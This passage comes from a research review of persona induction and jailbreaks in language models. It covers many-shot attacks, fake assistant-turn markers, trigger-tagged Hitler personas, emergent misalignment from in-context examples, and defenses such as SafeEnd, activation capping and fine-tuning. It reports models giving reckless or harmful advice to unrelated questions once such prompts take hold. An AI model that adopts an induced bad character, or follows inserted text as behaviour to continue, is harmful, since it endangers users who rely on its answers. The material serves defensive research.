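The constant b is the log of the prior odds, and it is well below zero for a persona that safety training has suppressed. The term γN^(1−α) is the evidence from the examples. An ideal reasoner would add the same amount of evidence for every example that fits the persona and not the default character, so the total would grow in proportion to N. The power law implies that later examples count for less, and α sets how much less. The term a·m is the effect of steering. If the model represents the persona along a straight line in its activations, adding a fixed amount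 along that line should shift the log odds by the same amount whatever the prompt contains.

Setting the log odds to zero gives the crossover, the number of examples at which the persona becomes more likely than the default:

N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

After fitting the four constants for Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers predicted its behavior at steering strengths they had left out of the fit. The predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured probabilities. The correlation was just as high for the 70-billion-parameter Llama, which needed only a few examples to switch. Any reasonable S-shaped curve would correlate well with data that climb from near 0% to near 100%, so these figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Predicting the crossover is a harder test, and the correlation for that was 0.97 for both the smaller Llama and Gemma 2 9B, and 0.91 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

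The equation describes averages over many prompts better than single answers. It also holds only for moderate steering. When Bigelow and colleagues steered very strongly in either direction, the answers fell to chance level even after many examples. In some models, such as Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

### Why a constant push only delays the switch

To illustrate what the equation implies for defense, we can use the invented values b = −6, a = 2, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. The log odds are then 2m − 6 + √N. A defender who steers against the persona uses a negative m. The table gives the probability that the model answers as the persona.

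| Number of examples | No steering | m = −1 | m = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.005% |
| 16 | 12% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 36 | 50% | 12% | 2% |
| 64 | 88% | 50% | 12% |
| 100 | 98% | 88% | 50% |
| 144 | 99.8% | 98% | 88% |

The crossover, where the probability reaches 50%, comes at 36 examples without steering, at 64 with m = −1 and at 100 with m = −2. Steering with m = −2 cuts the probability from 50% to 2% at 36 examples but barely reduces it at 144. This is because steering subtracts a fixed amount from the log odds, while the evidence keeps growing with the length of the prompt. A defender could increase the steering as the prompt gets longer, but would eventually reach strengths at which the model breaks down.

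Safety training that only lowers the prior has the same weakness. Changing b from −6 to −12 in this example moves the crossover from 36 examples to 144, which protects a model with a short context window but not one whose context window can hold several novels.

A floor such as activation capping behaves differently because its correction grows as the model moves further from the Assistant. If a floor kept the log odds in the example from rising above −2, the probability would stay at or below 12%, whether the attacker supplied 64 examples or 10,000.

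That guarantee depends on the examples acting only through the direction the floor controls, which is doubtful. Capped models in the role-play tests still gave many harmful answers. Bigelow and colleagues also recalculated the persona direction with examples already in the prompt, and it changed abruptly after the first example. A floor on a fixed direction might therefore miss part of what a long prompt does. Lu and colleagues' published tests of capping used persona prompts and conversations, so they did not test the prediction for many-shot attacks.

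### A task instead of a character

The good fit doesn't settle whether the examples install a character, because the equation applies to any behavior a model can infer from a prompt. Bigelow and colleagues showed this with a task that involves no persona. The model labeled sentences from financial news as positive, neutral or negative, after seeing examples in which the labels' meanings were swapped, so that good news might be labeled "negative". The same equation predicted how quickly the model adopted the swapped labels, with a correlation of 0.96, although the model needed many more examples than it did for the personas.

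On the task account, the model infers from a many-shot jailbreak that its task is to answer each question fully, just as it might infer from other examples that its task is to translate English into French. On the persona account, the model also infers a kind of speaker, with traits that go beyond what the examples contain.

The two accounts may overlap more than this suggests. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) treats a persona as one kind of task. The researchers gave chat models lists of first-person statements by one persona and asked for another statement. As the list grew, the model's internal state moved toward the pattern associated with that persona, and in individual sequences a combination of such patterns accounted for up to 85% of the variation. If a model infers personas and tasks through the same mechanism, the open question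 is how much else it takes on along with the persona or task.

One test would be to follow the harmful examples with an unrelated question, such as who the model is or how to treat a cold. The answers should change if the examples have changed the model's character, but not if they have only taught it a rule about answering every question. Some experiments with harmful examples have found such changes. Researchers could test this more directly by tracking the persona state in the model's internals as the examples accumulate, then holding it fixed to see whether the model still answers R. If it does, the change of character didn't cause the compliance.

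### Examples as a kind of training

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose a different mechanism in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*. They argue that reading harmful examples changes a model roughly as fine-tuning on them would, except that the change disappears once the prompt is gone. In fine-tuning, each example adjusts the weights slightly to make its answer more likely. Earlier theoretical work found that reading examples can produce changes of a similar form in a network without altering its stored weights.

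The evidence comes from one harmful request, tested on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The researchers mapped the models' activations for ordinary harmful and harmless requests, then put 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 harmful examples before the test request. With one example, the test request's activations lay among those of harmful requests. They moved steadily across the map as the number of examples increased, and with 16 they lay among those of harmless requests.

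An accumulation of evidence would also produce this drift. It is also unclear whether the model had stopped recognizing the harm, because the measurement comes from the last token of the input, where Zhao and colleagues found that activity mostly reflects whether the model will refuse. The drift may therefore mean that the model became less likely to refuse while still recognizing the harm.

The mathematics doesn't fully explain the growth of the attack either. Chen and colleagues approximate the shift in the activations Z for a request x as

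ΔZ(x) ≈ −(η/N) Σ ∇Z(x)·∇L_i

where L_i is the loss on the i-th example, ∇ marks how Z or L_i changes with the weights, and η is the size of the step. The sum is divided by N, so it is an average. If the examples are much alike, doubling their number leaves the average about the same, and the formula gives a stronger attack only if η grows with the prompt. The approximation also assumes a small change, whereas a successful many-shot attack reverses the model's behavior.

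Contrary evidence could help distinguish this account from inference. If a model infers what sort of text it is reading, a sentence that offers another explanation for the examples, such as a warning that someone is trying to trick the assistant, might cancel most of their effect at once. If the examples work like training steps, we would expect the same sentence to cancel less of it.

### Long prompts without harmful examples

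A third possibility is that length itself weakens refusal. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared harmful examples with three alternatives: harmless examples, one example repeated many times, and meaningless text. In several open models, the alternatives weakened refusal about as much as the harmful examples did, and sometimes more. Prompt length mattered more than the number of examples.

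Every account so far has trouble explaining these results. Meaningless text isn't evidence for a harmful character, it doesn't define a task, and a model fine-tuned on it would have no obvious reason to start answering R. Kim and colleagues also found no clear benefit from examples on varied topics, whereas Anil and colleagues did. Kim's team suggests that the source of the examples may explain the difference, since they used public datasets while Anil's team generated examples with a model.

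This comparison calls for caution because the main tests began with an instruction that gave the model a secret role, and the models largely resisted when a safe instruction replaced it. The long filler may have worked by weakening the model's resistance to the secret-role instruction, in which case the attack still depended on a persona prompt. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B was also consistent with the other accounts, since harmful examples made it much more compliant than harmless ones did. The unexpected result appeared only after Meta had trained the model to refuse.

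Length can't explain everything either. Bigelow and colleagues' prompts were short yes/no questions, and the larger Llama adopted a persona after only a few of them. In Anil and colleagues' experiment, examples about discrimination failed where varied examples succeeded. It seems most likely that a very long prompt makes a model's refusals less reliable, while its content pushes the model toward a particular behavior.

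### Training a model to ignore the false assistant

The power law suggested that training could only delay a many-shot attack. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (April 2025) reports a more hopeful result from combining fine-tuning with input cleaning, for Llama 3.1 8B and prompts of up to 48 examples. Input cleaning removes the special markers that separate a user's turns from the assistant's. An attacker then can't insert exchanges that look exactly like the model's own earlier answers, and has to invent substitute markers.

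The training set had about 4,000 items. Some were many-shot attacks in which the false assistant insulted users or answered harmful questions, but the last answer was a polite reply or a refusal. Half of these attacks used the real markers and half used invented ones. The model trained only on the last answer, not on the bad ones before it. The other items, ordinary conversations and number puzzles that the model had to solve from examples, were included to preserve its ability to learn from a prompt.

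The next table gives the share of appropriate answers to the longest attacks, averaged over two language-model judges. These attacks contained 48 examples, except those for the third set of harmful questions, which contained 28. The fine-tuning data came from the same sources as the insults and the first set of harmful questions.

| Attack | Original model | Cleaning only | Fine-tuning only | Both |
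|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | 3.5% | 36.5% | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Harmful questions, first set | 55% | 99% | 98% | 97.5% |
| Harmful questions, second set | 71% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Harmful questions, third set | 78.5% | 100% | 96% | 99.5% |

Fine-tuning also flattened the curve, so in most tests extra examples no longer made a harmful answer more likely. This contradicts Anil and colleagues' finding that training doesn't change the slope. The researchers attribute the flatter curve to training on attacks with invented markers. For the first set of harmful questions, the curve still sloped, and they estimated that jailbreaks would begin at around 256 examples, about four times as much text as they could fit in the model's context window. So the defense may stop some many-shot attacks but only increase the number of examples that others need.

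In the Bayesian equation, flattening the curve means reducing γ, the weight of each example, instead of just lowering b. The fine-tuned model still learned a new task from examples as well as before, and it refused fewer harmless requests than the original. So a developer doesn't have to damage ordinary in-context learning to stop the attack. This modestly favors the persona account, in which the model could learn that a false assistant's behavior is no guide to its own. A supporter of the task account could reply that the model has learned an exception for harmful tasks. Fine-tuning did make the model's style worse, as judges more often preferred the original model's replies in long, friendly conversations.

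The success of cleaning could also be evidence for a character, because cleaning left the questions and answers in place and only stopped the answers from looking like the model's own. A simple pattern of questions and answers should have survived that change. But the researchers suspect that an 8-billion-parameter model just couldn't make sense of the unfamiliar markers. On Claude 2.0, Anil and colleagues found that substitute markers left the slope about the same and, if anything, made the attack more effective. Inside the model, the substitutes came to resemble the real markers as the examples went on.

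The same researchers tried to defend the model by steering it with directions related to who was speaking. Every version was either too weak to stop the attack or so strong that it also disrupted normal use of the prompt. Their directions differed from Bigelow and colleagues', but the worked example would lead us to expect this outcome.

### One refusal at the end of the prompt

A defender can also add text to the prompt. When Anil and colleagues placed examples of refusals before a 205-example attack, its success rate fell only from 61% to 54%. Surrounding the prompt with a plain warning about jailbreaks reduced it to 2%. The warning contained no examples, so an account that adds up examples doesn't explain its effect. The effect makes more sense if the model is inferring what the examples are, because the warning offers another explanation for them. However, the experiment doesn't rule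 out the possibility that a strong instruction simply overrides a pattern.

Chen and colleagues' defense, SafeEnd, adds a single fixed exchange after the attacker's request, in which a user asks for something harmful and the assistant refuses. It needs no training and no access to the model's internals, and it added about 0.05 seconds to the time Llama took to answer. On requests from HarmBench, it had these effects on many-shot attacks:

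| Model | Attack success without defense | With SafeEnd |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5% | 4.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 39.5% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 4.2% |

The paper gives the number of examples in the attacks on the two open models as 32 in one place and as larger numbers in another. This discrepancy matters little because the defense's effect is so large, and attack success on Llama stayed at or below 4.2% with up to 256 examples. Refusals of harmless questions on XSTest rose only from 9.0% to 9.2% in Llama and from 19.3% to 19.7% in Qwen. By comparison, a training-based defense called MUSE left attack success on Llama at 25.0% and raised Llama's refusals of harmless questions to 28.0%.

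Chen and colleagues argue that the refusal acts as a training step in the opposite direction from the harmful examples, and that one refusal can outweigh many such examples because safety training has made refusals unusually powerful. But on Llama, attack success was 58.0% with the refusal at the start of the prompt, 42.5% in the middle and 4.2% at the end. If the refusal acted as a powerful training step, attack success should have been lower when it came at the start. The claim that the added exchange shifts the activations at the attacker's request also has a problem, because a model that reads from left to right has already processed the request when it reaches the exchange. The refusal must act later, where the model begins its answer.

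If every example counts equally, the Bayesian account doesn't predict the result either. With the invented values above and no steering, 32 harmful examples give the persona a probability of about 42%. Under Bigelow and colleagues' rule for examples that don't match, adding one refusal lowers this only to about 35%.

The result does fit a model that gives great weight to whatever came last. Lu and colleagues found something similar in conversations, where the latest user message largely determined the model's position on the Assistant Axis. A recent refusal could bring back the Assistant persona, or the model could just be copying the most recent pattern. Measuring the persona state with the refusal at the start, middle and end of the prompt would help distinguish these explanations.

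SafeEnd also cut the success rate of two kinds of multi-turn attack to 0.0% on all four models, in one case from 100.0%. That is a large effect for one fixed exchange, and the defense should be tested against attackers who know about it. They could write the request so that the model treats the added refusal as part of the story and returns to the earlier question.

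## Whether the new character does harm that nobody asked for

If a jailbreak only unlocks the answer to R, we should expect no harm beyond that answer. But if it gives the model a character with bad dispositions, we should also expect harmful answers to innocent questions, such as how to make friends in a new city. A filter that checks only the question won't flag it, because the question is harmless.

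A model can also keep giving harmful answers after the first request without doing harm that nobody asked for. *Many-Turn Jailbreaking* (2025) found that models that had answered one harmful question could also answer follow-up questions. A second attack on an unrelated subject sometimes succeeded even when the first had failed. The user requested each harmful answer, so a lasting loss of refusal would explain these results without any change of character.

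Role-play prompts can make it hard to tell whether harm was requested, as with the tax evader's question about overhead costs. A cleaner test uses questions unrelated to the rest of the prompt.

### The same advice as an example and as a document

Researchers first found emergent misalignment in fine-tuned models. Nikita Afonin and colleagues then reported that examples in the prompt alone can produce it. According to *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), Afonin's team attributed the effect to a conflict between safety and following the context, and found that instructions to put the context first made the effect stronger.

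That explanation doesn't settle which part of the context matters. A prompt full of bad examples contains harmful text and also lays it out as a series of answers for the model to continue. Liu and colleagues separated the text from the layout by presenting eight pieces of reckless advice, about either finance or extreme sports, in two ways. In one version, each piece was an assistant's answer to a user's question, and the prompt ended with a new question and an empty space for the next answer. In the other, the same answers appeared word for word as excerpts from documents to consult, without the users' questions.

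Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then answered 64 test questions under each version. The team did this with ten separate sets of eight pieces of advice, for 640 answers per version and subject. Claude Opus 4.8 scored the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, so gibberish didn't count.

After the finance examples, 30.6% of Gemini's answers were misaligned, compared with 0.6% after the documents, a gap of 30.0 percentage points. For sports, the figures were 32.3% and 0.8%, a gap of 31.6 points. All ten sets showed a gap in the same direction.

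Some of the 64 questions concerned money or physical danger, where a model could give a bad answer just by repeating the kind of advice it had read. So the researchers removed every question close to finance, physical or medical risk, illegality or personal crisis. The remaining 35 covered subjects such as wishes, philosophy and creative writing. The rates hardly changed. They were 28.6% after finance examples and 31.4% after sports examples, compared with 1.1% and 1.4% after documents.

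A different set of 35 questions, written by other researchers to bring out bad traits, produced gaps of 51 to 68 points across four prompt layouts. One question came from someone who felt isolated after moving abroad. After the examples, Gemini told them to cut off all contact with friends and family back home, whereas after the documents it suggested learning a few phrases and getting to know people.

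Human raters confirmed the automatic judge's finding that eight examples of bad advice made Gemini give harmful answers to questions unrelated to the advice. Two people rated 320 of the original answers without knowing which prompt produced each one, and a third settled their few disagreements. They found misalignment in 31.3% of the answers after finance examples and in none after finance documents. For sports, they found it in 26.3% after examples and 1.3% after documents.

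### Text to continue

Further experiments narrowed down what Gemini was responding to. It gave no misaligned answers when the finance advice kept its question-and-answer layout but was labelled as examples of what not to do. With a plain log of an assistant's earlier answers, 3.9% of Gemini's answers were misaligned. Adding a request to continue in the same way raised this to 52.3%, and adding the request to the documents raised the rate from zero to 68.0%.

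The request alone might have done damage, so the researchers also wrote safe advice on the same subjects, with each piece within two words of the length of its harmful counterpart. The table gives the share of misaligned answers to the 35 unrelated questions.

| Advice in the documents | Request to continue | Finance | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | No | 0.0% | 1.4% |
| Harmful | Yes | 54.3% | 54.3% |
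| Safe | No | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Safe | Yes | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Only the combination of harmful advice and a request to continue had a large effect. Reading harmful text alone had almost no effect, which is reassuring for anyone running systems that have to read a lot of it.

The team also replaced the examples with a description of a misaligned persona, which was at least as effective at making Gemini give misaligned answers. On the full set of 64 questions, the description produced misaligned answers 68.8% of the time for finance and 42.2% for sports, compared with 41.4% and 23.4% for the examples in the same experiment. A description of a safe persona produced none.

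### Obeying an instruction or playing a character

Liu and colleagues warn that ordinary instruction following would produce the pattern in the table. They asked the model to keep the "response pattern, style, attitude, and decision rule" of the earlier text. A model that obeyed would be reckless after reckless advice and sensible after sensible advice. On this reading, the user requested the harm by asking for the attitude.

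This objection seems right about the table but weaker against the original comparison. Neither that experiment nor the four later layouts included a request to imitate the examples. Gemini had to infer from the layout what kind of answer should come next, and it generalized broadly. The finance examples were just as consistent with recklessness about money alone, yet Gemini also gave harmful advice to a lonely emigrant.

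The persona selection model would explain this breadth the same way it explains the insecure-code result: someone who gives such advice probably cares little about other people's welfare in general. But a broad rule, such as "answer every question recklessly", would produce much the same answers, and the bad advice would be just as harmful to the person who gets it.

Measurements inside a model could help here. The researchers studied gpt-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI, and looked for a direction that represented the special effect of combining harmful advice with the request. They calculated it from the average activations in the four conditions:

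(harmful with request − harmful without) − (safe with request − safe without)

The same formula, applied to projections on this direction with new questions and new finance advice, gave a clearly positive result of 24.7. A direction found with finance prompts also worked for sports. The 24.7 is hard to interpret, however, because the request barely changed the average projection for harmful advice, which was 235.8 without the request and 232.4 with it. If those averages come from the same measurement, the positive result must come from the safe prompts, where the request would have lowered the projection by about 28.

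Steering then failed to show that the direction caused the bad answers. Without steering, 20.3% of answers to the finance prompts that included the request were misaligned. Subtracting the direction at three increasing strengths gave rates of 12.5%, 12.5% and 18.8%, so the strongest steering reduced misalignment least. Random directions gave rates between 6% and 22%. If the direction caused the bad answers, adding it should have raised the rate, but the rate fell to 9.4%. Liu and colleagues therefore do not claim that this activity causes the behavior.

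This means their experiments found no evidence inside the model for the persona explanation, but it doesn't refute that explanation. The team looked for the effect of combining two features of a prompt, which may not be the same as a character, and studied only one fairly small model. They also didn't measure the Assistant Axis or test whether holding the model at the Assistant end of that axis would improve its answers to unrelated questions.

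### A character made of harmless facts

Prompts that contain no harmful advice and no instruction to imitate anything give stronger evidence for a character. *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, by Berczi, Kim and colleagues, gave models a list of questions and first-person answers about Adolf Hitler's life, such as his birthplace, favorite music and daily habits, without naming him. Each answer was true and harmless, and none expressed a political or moral opinion.

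With about six of these facts in the prompt, Llama 3.3 70B identified itself as Hitler half the time, and with about ten it usually did. The researchers also asked five questions unrelated to the facts, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world and what it would wish for. An automatic judge scored the answers for alignment from 0 to 100. The average fell from about 92 to about 53, and the researchers report scores of 20 to 30 with 32 facts. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 took on the identity almost as readily, but its alignment score stayed between 70 and 80.

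A rule about answering questions recklessly can't explain this, because the prompt contained no recklessness to copy. The model had to recognize whose biography it was reading and supply that person's views from its training. Lists of facts that didn't point to a well-known character, such as those about German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names, produced essentially no change of persona, even with 90 items.

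This is much harder for a content filter to catch than a many-shot jailbreak, because each fact is harmless on its own and so are the later questions. A developer could train a filter to recognize Hitler's biography, but can't list every character with bad values that a model might have picked up in training.

The size of the harm is less certain. Asking a Hitler persona how it would rule the world invites a monstrous answer, which may not harm the user who reads it. On a broader set of 38 questions, which included daily life, science and the role of AI in society, Llama's average alignment fell only from about 91 to 74, partly because the persona had little effect on many of the answers. The persona changed what the model said about its values, but it affected ordinary help much less.

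A model can also speak as a character without accepting the character's beliefs. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, used prompts and similar lists of facts to make models play historical figures such as Darwin. The models asserted the figures' outdated beliefs, but their internal representations of which statements were true changed little. Installing a character by prompt may therefore be a fairly shallow change, but a bad answer would still be just as harmful to someone who relied on it.

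In another experiment by Berczi and colleagues, the change of character depended on a trigger. They mixed tagged Hitler facts with an equal number of untagged answers in the voice of an ordinary AI. Llama then answered tagged questions as Hitler and stayed much closer to the Assistant on untagged ones. Someone who tested the model only with untagged questions could therefore conclude that its character was normal.

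Other experiments tested more ordinary questions and milder personas. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models on a sample of prompts that people had sent to chatbots. On a scale from 0 to 100 for evil, the models' answers averaged about 50 when the system prompt told them to be evil, and 17 when the prompt instead contained eight evil answers to questions about values. An instruction to be evil is close to a request for harm, so the second figure is better evidence that the behavior spreads to other questions. However, the eight answers already showed broadly bad values, unlike Liu's narrow advice about finance or sports.

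Personas without evil intent seem to have a much smaller effect. *The Shadow Self* (2026) compared AI agents that had cautious or public-spirited personas with agents that had selfish or risk-tolerant ones. On one measure of misaligned behavior, the rates were 17.62% for the first group and 21.75% for the second. A selfish or risk-tolerant persona might make an agent somewhat less careful, but most of the misbehavior occurred with either kind of persona.

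### When one person writes the prompt and another asks the question

This kind of spread is more dangerous when the person asking the question didn't write the rest of the prompt. An attacker who fills a prompt with reckless advice and then asks about loneliness will mostly harm themselves. But companies add instructions, sample answers, search results and the output of other software to a user's question, and the user may never see them.

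Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reported that Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, had posted Nazi references in July 2025, in some cases without any prompting. The developers blamed an update to the code around the chatbot and removed the outdated code responsible. Musk also said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Nobody published measurements of the model's persona state, so the incident can't establish that its character had changed, but it does show that harm nobody requested can come from a source other than an attacking user or the model's training.

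Liu and colleagues tested whether the apparent source of the bad advice matters. They placed the same answers either in the model's own earlier turns or in an external tool's results, then asked a new question with or without the request to continue. The table gives the share of misaligned answers, out of 105 in each condition.

| Model and subject | Own answers, no request | Own answers, with request | Tool results, no request | Tool results, with request |
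|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, finance | 4.8% | 52.4% | 0.0% | 44.8% |
| Gemini, sports | 1.0% | 45.7% | 1.0% | 45.7% |
| Grok, finance | 0.0% | 35.2% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Grok, sports | 0.0% | 19.0% | 0.0% | 1.9% |

Gemini continued the pattern of bad answers regardless of their source, while Grok 4.1 mostly did so only when the answers appeared to be its own. In that case, Grok called for immediate execution when asked how society should treat criminals. When the same bad answers came from a tool, it declined to continue the pattern and recommended rehabilitation.

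Grok's behavior fits a persona account, because a model's own earlier words are evidence about the character it is playing, while a tool's output is not. Gemini's behavior looks more like simply obeying the request. The difference between the models is large, but the evidence for Grok's split comes from only seven groups of questions and fell just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. Gemini's measured rates are also probably too low, since a human rater found misalignment in all 11 sampled answers that followed a request to continue, whereas the automatic judge had flagged two.

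Documents retrieved by a search system did little harm unless the prompt asked Gemini to follow their behavior. With that request, unsafe answers rose from 1.0% to 18.8% on finance questions and from 2.6% to 54.5% on sports questions. The finance documents had only a weak effect on the broader questions, where 7 of 256 answers were misaligned.

A short system message that described the inserted text as untrusted evidence stopped the effect in Gemini. The researchers used two attacks, one with a direct request to continue and one with a false claim of special authority. Without the system message, 40.0% to 56.2% of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. With it, 0 of 105 were misaligned for both attacks and both subjects. The user's message was the same in both conditions, so the system message caused the difference.

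The attacks were fixed in advance, and nobody tried to write one that would defeat the message. The defense also depends on the developer knowing which text to distrust, so it wouldn't help a company that had put bad examples into its own instructions. Still, the result suggests the change in Gemini was shallow. If the model had taken on a persistent bad character, we wouldn't expect one message about the source of some text to prevent every misaligned answer.

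### Models that resist

In the first round of tests, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned answers after either the examples or the documents. Kimi K2.5 showed a small effect after examples of false beliefs, where 6.2% of its answers were misaligned, compared with zero, and almost no effect after finance advice. Smaller open models from the Qwen and Mistral families mostly refused or became incoherent, even with 128 examples.

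The evidence for resistance is weaker than the evidence that Gemini is vulnerable. The first round had only 32 answers per condition, and zero out of 32 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 also judged its own answers. But even 9% would be far below Gemini's 40.6% in the same round, so the models seem to differ.

Gemini became more resistant as the prompt grew. The rate after finance examples was about 40% with two to eight examples, but fell to 9.4% with 32 and 7.8% with 64 because Gemini refused more often. Many-shot jailbreaks usually show the opposite trend. The test used a single set of examples, so their content may have mattered as much as their number. If the pattern holds, a long prompt that gets a model to answer R need not make it harmful on other subjects. None of these experiments tested this directly by jailbreaking a model into answering a request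 like R and then asking it innocent questions.

A content defense that reads only the user's question is not enough for susceptible models, because it would allow the lonely emigrant's question and the model would still give harmful advice. A developer has to judge the quality of the answers, keep the model's persona stable, or stop the model from treating inserted text as behavior to continue. These results give little reason to expect resistant models to do harm beyond what the user requested, so the case for content defenses is stronger for those models.

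A developer can't assume that resistance to one character extends to others. GPT-4.1 kept a fairly high alignment score while claiming to be Hitler. Berczi and colleagues also gave it material about the Terminator, the film character who is a killer in 1984 and a protector in 1995. With one item in the prompt and the date set to 1984, about 44% of its answers matched the evil version. The share rose to 70–79% with more items.

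## Whether prompted and trained-in bad characters are the same thing

A model can take on a bad character through a prompt or through fine-tuning. Safety frameworks generally treat a harmful answer as misuse if the character was prompted and as misalignment if it was trained in.

If jailbreaks and bad training put a model into the same internal state, a defense that detects or corrects that state should work against both. If the states differ, a defense developed on jailbreaks could miss a badly trained model.

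### A feature common to jailbreaks and fine-tuning

The best-known evidence for a common state comes from OpenAI. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code or on wrong answers in a single subject, such as health, law or car maintenance. The models became broadly misaligned. When a user asked for ten ways to make money quickly, the first suggestions from the model trained on bad car advice were robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

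The team used a sparse autoencoder to find out what had changed inside the models. This is a separate network that breaks each token's activations down into a few directions, called features, from a large set. Here the set had 2.1 million features, and each token used 64 of them. A feature often responds to a recognizable kind of text, so people can guess what it represents by reading that text. The team trained the autoencoder on the base version of GPT-4o, so its features describe patterns that the model learned before any fine-tuning on bad advice.

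The researchers then gave the original model and the fine-tuned models the same 44 questions and measured how much each feature's average activity rose after fine-tuning. They steered the original model with each of the 1,000 features whose activity rose most, and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving at least 90% of answers coherent. Subtracting these features from the fine-tuned models made the models better behaved.

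The strongest of the ten, the "toxic persona" feature, responds most in web text to quotes from morally questionable characters, such as a wartime pilot joking about firing on a crowd. Adding the feature to the original GPT-4o made the model answer like a cartoonish villain. Subtracting it almost eliminated misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but worked less well on the one trained on bad legal advice, according to OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025).

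The same feature responds to persona jailbreaks. Wang and colleagues measured its peak activity on 15,000 jailbreak prompts collected online and 15,000 harmless instructions, and used another model to pick out the jailbreaks that describe a rule-breaking character in detail. A random persona jailbreak activated the feature more than a random harmless instruction 96% of the time, and more than a random jailbreak of another kind 93% of the time. The researchers had selected the feature by studying fine-tuned models, without using jailbreaks.

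Versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini that were rewarded for giving wrong answers sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they were playing a character other than ChatGPT. One of the characters they named was DAN, which a well-known family of jailbreaks prompts models to play.

The evidence is weaker for jailbreaks than for fine-tuning. A prompt that describes a vicious character may activate the feature through its text alone, even if the model doesn't adopt the character. The steering experiments covered the original and fine-tuned models, not a model under a jailbreak, so they didn't test whether subtracting the feature would stop a persona jailbreak.

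Wang and colleagues also have a plausible explanation of why fine-tuning strengthens the feature. When they added the feature to the original GPT-4o, the model became better at predicting every set of wrong advice and worse at predicting almost every set of correct advice. Training can therefore easily make the wrong answers more likely by activating a toxic character. This also brings in the character's other habits, although the training data doesn't require them.

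A bad character seems to involve more than the toxic persona feature. Several of the other nine features represent sarcasm or satire. Steering with the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but not state more falsehoods, while steering with a sarcasm feature did increase falsehoods. No single feature reproduced the behavior of any fine-tuned model. A persona jailbreak that activates the toxic persona feature may therefore reproduce only part of what bad training does.

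### The weakening of the Assistant

Fine-tuning on bad advice also weakens features that belong to the model's usual character. OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examined the features whose activity fell most. Many of them respond to explanations, practical advice or the answers in question-and-answer text.

The feature whose activation fell most, which OpenAI calls the "assistant persona" feature, is strongly active on the marker that opens the Assistant's turn. Adding it back reduced misalignment to below 1% in every misaligned model, and fewer than 1% of answers were incoherent. But subtracting similar features from the original GPT-4o often did little to make it misaligned. OpenAI concludes that the toxic features drive misalignment and the assistant features protect against it.

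This asymmetry would help explain why distance from the Assistant predicts harm only loosely. A model playing an angel and a model playing a demon have both moved away from the Assistant, but only the demon persona pushes the model toward harm. OpenAI speculates that every change of persona involves suppressing the default one, but its experiments covered only misaligned models.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. It compared models fine-tuned on subtly harmful advice with models fine-tuned on good advice in the same subject, so the subject couldn't account for the difference. Fine-tuning on harmful advice strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play, and weakened features for refusal, empathy, responses to people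 in crisis and the assistant's identity.

In Gemma 3 27B, one of the strengthened features responds to attempts to turn the assistant into an "uncensored" or "evil" version of itself. Adding it to a well-behaved model made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after training on harmful advice. The team could also repair models using OpenAI's approach. Strengthening a feature for claims about the assistant's role cut misaligned answers from 22.9% to 1.7% in a Llama model trained on bad medical advice.

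These effects are specific to certain features. Randomly chosen features from the same pool caused almost no misalignment in the three models where they were tested. Only about a fifth of the features that looked relevant could cause it. In Gemma 2 and Qwen, the feature that was best at causing misalignment did not reliably remove it from fine-tuned models. That is a problem for the idea of one common bad state, because subtracting the feature that creates such a state should also undo it.

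### Training a character in on purpose

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* finds a direction for a trait such as evil without using an autoencoder. It subtracts the model's average activations under a system prompt that encourages the opposite trait from those under a prompt that encourages the trait. A system prompt that calls for evil therefore moves the model along this persona vector by construction. Examples of the trait in the prompt also raise the projection, even before the model starts to answer. Narrow harmful fine-tuning moves models along the same directions. Because these directions are derived entirely from prompts, this result supports the idea that prompted and trained-in bad characters share a representation.

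*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how models with a trained-in bad character respond to bad prompts. The researchers collected questions about health, careers and car maintenance, and had GPT-5 answer them as an evil assistant, a flattering one or one that makes up facts. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B on the answers, using 6,000 per subject for each character.

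The evil-trained models gave malicious answers on subjects outside their training, and their scores on a general knowledge test barely changed. Training on wrong advice without a character produced almost no misalignment. This conflicts with the results of Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, even though the wrong advice came from their data. The two teams used different models and judges, and it is unclear which difference explains the conflict.

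The researchers then tested 100 harmful instructions in what they call persona-aligned prompts. These prompts match the attitude of a bad character but don't disguise the request or use the usual language of role-play. An attack counted as successful only if the answer contained usable code or steps.

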